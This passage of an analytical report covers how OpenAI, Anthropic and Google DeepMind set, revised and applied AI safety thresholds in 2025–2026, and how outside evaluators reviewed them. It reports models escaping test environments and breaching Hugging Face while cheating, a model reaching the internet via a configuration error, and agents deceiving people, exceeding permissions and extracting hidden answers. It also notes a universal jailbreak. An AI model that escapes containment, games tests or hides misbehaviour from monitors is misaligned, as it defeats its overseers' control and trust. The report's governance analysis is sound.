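Anthropic has avoided some of these disputes by not fixing its tests in advance. Instead, it must argue in its risk reports that the danger is acceptable, and it concedes that people may disagree about what makes a good argument. Its experience with an earlier threshold suggests that such disagreement is likely. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, it admitted that this had required "assessments that are more subjective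 than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who decides a close case

When the evidence is unclear, the result depends heavily on who decides. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's advice.

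At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who administers its policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how development proceeds. They then share the decision with the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't specify who sits on the body that decides.

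Outsiders have a limited role. OpenAI plans to use third-party testers when it thinks a release warrants them and they are available. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model meets the automated-research threshold and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. The Trust can also request one. The reviewers publish their opinions, but the chief executive and the officer make the decision.

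All three companies can also take competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It must announce the change, keep its protection stronger than the rival's and conclude that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind may consider whether a similar model with weaker safeguards is already public. OpenAI's conditions are stricter, but each company makes the comparison itself, and both policies could let risk rise gradually.

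### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties. It is both the framework that California law requires and a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where it does more than the law requires. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in separate documents.

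OpenAI's two documents share much of their wording. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the newer document's middle and top tiers closely match High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the newer document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it counts a single incident as a disaster if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

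The newer document makes weaker commitments about training. Its assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might evade oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards, but no tier requires it to halt development. OpenAI's strongest promise about training is therefore in the document it did not designate as its legal framework, so a state may find that promise harder to enforce.

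### A comparison of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in industries where failures can kill people, and covered how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern that process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so the low scores were partly due to developers not adopting one another's better ideas. Nearly all the developers failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept, to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unknown dangers.

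The study graded the companies' written policies, so the low scores do not prove that the companies were careless in practice. A developer might take precautions it never published, or ignore the ones it did. The totals also depend on which criteria the researchers chose and how they weighted them. The finding about pausing is easier to check, and the current policies mostly support it. OpenAI has a rule requiring it to halt, but the wording leaves room for dispute about when. Google DeepMind still does not require safeguards against misuse before further training.

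Two of the leading frameworks have changed since the study, so their December 2025 scores are for versions no longer in force. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a complete rewrite in February 2026 and had amended the rewrite four times by July. Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 in April.

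## When and why have AI developers changed their own thresholds?

OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their safety frameworks as their models approached the limits in the old versions. Both loosened their rules on training, though OpenAI also added protection against misaligned models and Anthropic promised more reporting. Google DeepMind covered more risks with each revision. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic then paused or delayed work on new models several times. A published threshold clearly required only one of these pauses, which covered only part of the work on a single model.

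### OpenAI's rewrite of April 2025

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in beta in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk for cyberattack, weapons, persuasion and the ability to act on their own. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it rated high or lower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate thresholds for release and further training.

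According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post summarising the beta's rules, OpenAI would also test for dangerous abilities at least once for every doubling of effective compute. This measure counts better algorithms as extra computation. A model with 16 times the effective compute of its predecessor would have needed at least four rounds of tests, three of them before the training run ended.

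Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, dropped this interval. OpenAI would test models before deployment, and during development only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that better reasoning methods now let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. Such improvements might never trigger a test based on computation alone, which is a good reason to add other triggers but a weaker reason to drop the interval for the large runs OpenAI was still conducting.

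OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It now tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and said it would address it through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts this decision but raises some concern about models' ability to manipulate and deceive. In May 2026 OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the separate framework it wrote for its legal duties. The earlier omission therefore seems to reflect OpenAI's definition of severe harm rather than a finding that persuasion was safe.

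Version 2 split up the old category for models acting on their own. OpenAI kept thresholds for AI self-improvement but moved two other risks to "research categories", which have no thresholds: models working for long periods without direction, and models copying themselves and resisting shutdown. OpenAI thought it did not yet understand these dangers well enough to track them formally. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list, partly because building them requires materials and expertise that are hard to get.

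OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards after a less careful rival's release. It said it would still be more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The same critique supports the clause on the grounds that lowering safeguards openly is better than doing so silently, but its author does not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival.

The beta had also promised that independent third parties would audit the test results, but Version 2 left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. The critique argues that OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise, and so calls the new wording weaker but more honest. Version 2 did tighten the rules on misalignment, which the beta had covered in one sentence. It added the requirement for protection before large-scale internal use.

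### Anthropic gives up its commitment to pause

Anthropic modeled the AI Safety Levels in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels. Each level had its own protections, and Anthropic committed to pause training if it could not put the next level's protections in place in time. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) notes that the company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but deliberately left the higher ones vague until it knew more about future models.

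Anthropic had already made exceptions to the commitment before dropping it. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 2.2, from May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders that level 3 security had to stop. About a week later, Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4.

Version 3.0 removed the general commitment on 24 February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Anthropic now promises a delay only in the two competitive situations described in the last section.

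Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models had come close to the thresholds, but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. TuttoTech reports that in biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. The company had also hoped its policy would help create industry standards and laws, but the American government now favoured competition over regulation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace.

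Measurement problems alone do not justify dropping the pause. Anthropic could have treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI has done with some of its models. But Anthropic would then have had to pause more often, while its rivals had no such obligation, so its decision depended mostly on Kaplan's argument about competition.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the rule. But he argues that people relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes later agreements harder, between companies and with governments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers stated goals. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz calls the new policy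 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. TuttoTech reports that other observers fear risk could now rise gradually without triggering an alarm.

The new policy does create some public obligations. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with target dates. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's weapons safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic reported meeting this goal in October, almost three months early. Outsiders can use these updates to check whether the company keeps to its plans, but missing a goal doesn't stop a training run.

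Anthropic has continued to adjust its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of the thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The July clarification makes the automated research threshold somewhat harder to reach, because it requires that research actually speed up.

### Google DeepMind adds lower levels

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under the framework, if a model triggered a warning before protections were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a critical level without them. An early edition of METR's survey found conditions for halting development in the policies of all three companies.

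The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended a level of security for each critical capability and added an approach to handling models that deceive their overseers. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The company attributed these revisions to work with outside experts and experience applying the framework.

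Version 3.1, of April 2026, introduced lower "tracked" levels for weapons and misalignment, which let the company identify a concern before a model reaches the critical level. This change tightens the framework, but the framework has also become less clear about who approves a response. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes an earlier text that named three company councils as examples of bodies that would do so. The current text refers only to a "governance function". It also has no general rule that halts training.

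| Date | Developer | Old rule | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Test at every doubling of effective compute | Test before deployment, and earlier if forecasts suggest severe risk | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Track persuasion | Handle persuasion outside the framework | Loosened |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | No clause on competitors | May lower safeguards on three conditions | Loosened |
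| April 2025 | OpenAI | One sentence on misalignment | Protection before large-scale internal use at High in cyber | Tightened |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Level 3 security covers more kinds of insider | Level 3 security covers fewer | Loosened |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | No level for manipulation | A critical level for manipulation | Tightened |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if protections are not ready | Delay in two competitive situations | Loosened |
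| February 2026 | Anthropic | Reports tied to particular models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months | Tightened |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Critical levels | Critical levels and lower tracked levels | Tightened |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear whether offsetting a slowdown counts as faster research | Research must actually speed up | Redefined |

### The Hugging Face incident

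In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Astra, the model OpenAI soon suspected had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattack, was not involved. OpenAI had rated its previous models no higher than High, so a capability below Critical was enough for a serious breach.

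OpenAI had anticipated this kind of danger in version 2 of its framework, but it required protection against misalignment only for large-scale internal use, and these models escaped during a test. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any setup that let the models execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece.

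OpenAI had also paused limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed, so the company withdrew access. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, started monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. In both cases, OpenAI reacted to something a model had done, and no test score had given it a reason to stop.

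### Astra and the August pauses

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions, including during training.

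Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. This is the clearest case of a threshold changing a training programme. The limit had existed for years, and OpenAI stopped work because test results indicated that a model might have crossed it. But OpenAI had never published the protections that a Critical model would need, so it decided what was safe enough only after it had such a model and a commercial reason to continue.

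On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its safeguards. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products."

The reasons are harder to separate than those for the Astra restrictions. In its August announcement, OpenAI said that both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra had made the work more urgent. But it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune also called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. That may be right for training, but OpenAI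 had already stopped other research work in July.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it designated Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level, and two days later it began a limited release. OpenAI had written in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it had not published an update when it designated Astra.

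### The September pause and a shelved release

On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company used the time to tighten security and block internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October.

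The monitoring rules OpenAI had adopted in August could justify stopping the run. They did not require OpenAI to stop all its most capable models, so OpenAI improvised that decision. The decision was reasonable because a configuration error that one model had found might have affected other runs too.

In the same month OpenAI shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If OpenAI rated the model Critical, like Astra, the framework's rule on adequate safeguards would have supported that decision. The reported problem was how the model used its abilities, which a capability score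 would not have revealed.

### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic at first suggested that it did not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's claim that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a step like OpenAI's. But Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had already found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

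Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so hacking ability could not have triggered a pause under it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities.

In November Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic had raised the standard it must meet before training. The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American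 developers are often only a few months apart.

This delay came before training on the new model began, so there was no snapshot to test, and a capability threshold could have applied only to a forecast of the model's capabilities. Anthropic instead asked whether its security and alignment work was good enough for the next model, which is closer to a safety case than to the "if-then" rules of 2023.

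Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported on 19 November that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report is an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, so it is weak evidence. Even if that part was the automated-research threshold, crossing it would have required a delay only if one of the policy's two competitive situations also applied.

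### How many pauses did a threshold require?

| Pause in 2026 | Reason given or reported | Did a published threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws internal access to a long-running model, before 20 July | Failures that tests had missed | No |
| OpenAI stops some uses of frontier models on research computers, July | Hugging Face incident | No |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work below a new security standard, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Yes |
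| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks and holds its largest run, August | Hugging Face incident, Astra and general progress | Partly, where the work involved Astra |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer | Alignment and security work | No |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | No |
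| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Possibly, under the rule on safeguards before release |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November to January | Higher internal standard | No |

The improvised pauses show that both companies were willing to accept some delay without a rule requiring it. They also show how little the written thresholds covered. The frameworks mainly limited models' capabilities, while most of the problems in 2026 concerned what models did during training and testing, and whether the barriers around them held.

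Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in September that companies had designed their older policies when the main concern was the release of a finished model, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*. OpenAI now also writes a safety assessment before any training run that it expects to significantly increase a model's capabilities.

An improvised pause also lets the developer decide when to end it. Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, outsiders had no published test for checking whether the new environments were safe enough.

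### OpenAI's promised framework

In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework." As of 1 December 2026, version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, still appeared to be the latest published.

OpenAI has published parts of a replacement. Its 28 September proposal to require safety documents before frontier reinforcement learning continues covers technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that is hard to predict. It said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

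By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It also described two reviews, one before a model moves from research to employee use and one before public release. Each review assesses whether the protections are adequate for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. During training, OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident the model will behave well. Alignment matters more later, when employees give the model access to company systems.

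This fits the problems of 2026 better than a capability threshold alone, because a moderately capable model with internet access can need stronger safeguards than a more capable one without it. But OpenAI's description is looser than a rule, since its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and there is no published limit for when the evidence is too weak to continue.

### A shared threshold based on prediction

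On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building models beyond each agreed level of capability. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a company be careful without falling behind competitors.

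The proposal would bring back an idea from the 2023 beta, a regular measure of progress that triggers safety work. But it would mainly use perplexity, together with other tests, instead of counting computation. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

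A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one in four lowers the perplexity to 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a threshold might take effect when a model's perplexity on an agreed text fell below a set figure.

This would be easier to apply than a phrase such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", and developers could calculate it throughout pre-training. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much better at hacking during reinforcement learning without exceeding the limit. OpenAI published its own models' scores to help establish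 a common measure, but they come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

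## Who checks whether a model has crossed a threshold, and has their review changed anything?

Developers decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one of their thresholds. Outside evaluators sometimes test the model or review the evidence, usually on terms negotiated with the developer. In response to their work, developers have repaired safeguards and corrected descriptions of evidence, and in November 2026 a review cast serious doubt on one of Anthropic's findings. But no developer is known to have rewritten a threshold because an outside evaluator objected to it.

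### How a company reaches a finding

A company usually starts with automated tests for a dangerous ability. If the model does badly, staff can rule out the ability fairly easily. Once the model gets nearly everything right, the tests no longer show how far its ability extends, and the company has to rely more on judgement.

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met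 the threshold.

METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest option was a chance below 50 per cent, so 16 people who each estimated a 40 per cent chance would have given the same answer as 16 who estimated almost none. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low estimates. Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more danger. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these staff hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

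METR also questioned what the finding could prove, because a model that cannot do a researcher's whole job might still run every experiment while people choose the research direction. That alone could speed up AI development dangerously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it made its finding. METR began the review in March and published it in May, too late to affect the model's training or release.

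### Access, money and the right to publish

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began weekly tests of OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025, using tools that were not public, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). OpenAI has a similar agreement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither institute depends on developers for money, but both depend on them for access. Under an early American scheme, described in Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could have a private company test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the government.

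Non-profits do much of the other outside testing. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this testing, though developers give it free use of their models. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed both non-profits and both government institutes among the outside bodies it had worked with.

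Anthropic will pay for one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer from the inside while doing other significant business with it.

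| Evaluator and developer | Access | Time | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI at OpenAI | Safeguards and some non-public tools | Weekly from May 2025 | British government | Unclear |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model, a version without its usual safeguards, and raw reasoning | Before release, June 2026 | METR's donors | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR at four developers | Internal models and non-public information | February to March 2026 | METR's donors | Each developer approved the use of its non-public evidence |
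| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Since October 2026 | METR's donors | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and approved staff | Four months from November 2026 | Unclear | Apollo, apart from redactions and unconfirmed staff statements |
| Accenture at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Early stage | Anthropic | More limited rights than METR's |

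Evaluators who accept no payment from developers avoid one conflict of interest, but a developer can still refuse them access next time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess. Evaluators also often have to trust what the developer tells them. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

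### The Frontier Risk Report

METR published its broadest review, the Frontier Risk Report, on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about how they used them. METR examined whether AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, could deliberately cause harm from inside these companies. It looked at what the agents could do, why they might try to cause harm, and whether the companies would stop them.

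For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR measured ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It judged motive from incidents found in public documents, its own tests and private reports by the companies, and from what training had rewarded. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to finish. METR knew of no agent that had, outside an artificial scenario, taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The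 companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test, which fits METR's finding about hard tasks better than any theory that the models were seeking power.

The report was a limited check on developers. METR gave each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public one, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also relied on statements it couldn't fully check, such as companies' assurances that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR assessed danger across whole companies, so it didn't settle whether any particular model had crossed its developer's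 threshold. METR thinks regular reviews of a company are a more promising way to assess misalignment than a single review when a model comes out.

### One model, three measurements

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

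GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates, depending on how testers treat the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
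| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A smaller example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. If the testers discard the four cheating attempts, the rate is three out of six, or 50 per cent. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so how testers count cheating on a few long tasks can change it substantially.

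If OpenAI had set a threshold at 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, and above it under either of the others. That method suits METR's usual aim of measuring honest work. But a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task properly, and finding exploits is a dangerous skill in cyberattacks. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids counting them as either failures or successes, but it meant throwing away all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

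METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so METR's conclusion relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

METR found the model's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared the incidents. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A test before release cannot distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour, and METR argued that doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

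OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's text. METR said it hadn't changed any conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on its private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### What outside review has changed

The clearest record of outside review changing a test method comes from gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone could retrain the models, so OpenAI first tried to make a dangerous version itself and asked outside experts to review its method. The model card, a document published with the models, lists which of the experts' recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it declined. Few other developers' documents show both.

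METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey had a smaller effect and left the finding unchanged. METR learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, and told Anthropic that the claim about "none of the participants" was therefore inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

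METR (2026) had earlier reviewed two versions of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, one from 11 February and the other from 3 March. METR's comments may have prompted some of the changes between them. It worried that the model might recognise tests and behave better during them, and recommended more investigation. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though again it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

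Government testers have had a more direct effect on safeguards. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method for getting past the model's refusals across an area of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it then fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. The review probably improved the safeguard, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI was unable to verify the final version properly.

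Thresholds that changed because of outside review are harder to find. Google DeepMind partly credited work with outside experts for its 2025 revisions, but that is weaker evidence than a case in which an evaluator disputed a finding and the developer then moved the threshold. In May, METR warned about faster research without full automation, which is relevant to Anthropic's July clarification of its research threshold, but no public evidence shows that the warning led to the clarification.

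### Anthropic's factor of two

METR's strongest challenge was to a finding about that same threshold, which depends on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than double.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

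METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A separate 11-week METR investigation, published the same day, found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. A threshold of two falls inside that interval, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about her colleagues' report as a reader, thought Anthropic already had.

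Access to newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

Outsiders could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D would show rivals how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR was worried about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a good reason to withhold research methods, but it also means the public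 must trust METR's judgement. METR was able to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. News that Anthropic had activated part of that policy followed two weeks later, but it was weakly sourced. If that part was the research threshold, Anthropic may be the first developer to change a threshold finding after outside review. But its own estimate was already close to two, so it might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

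### Evaluators inside the companies

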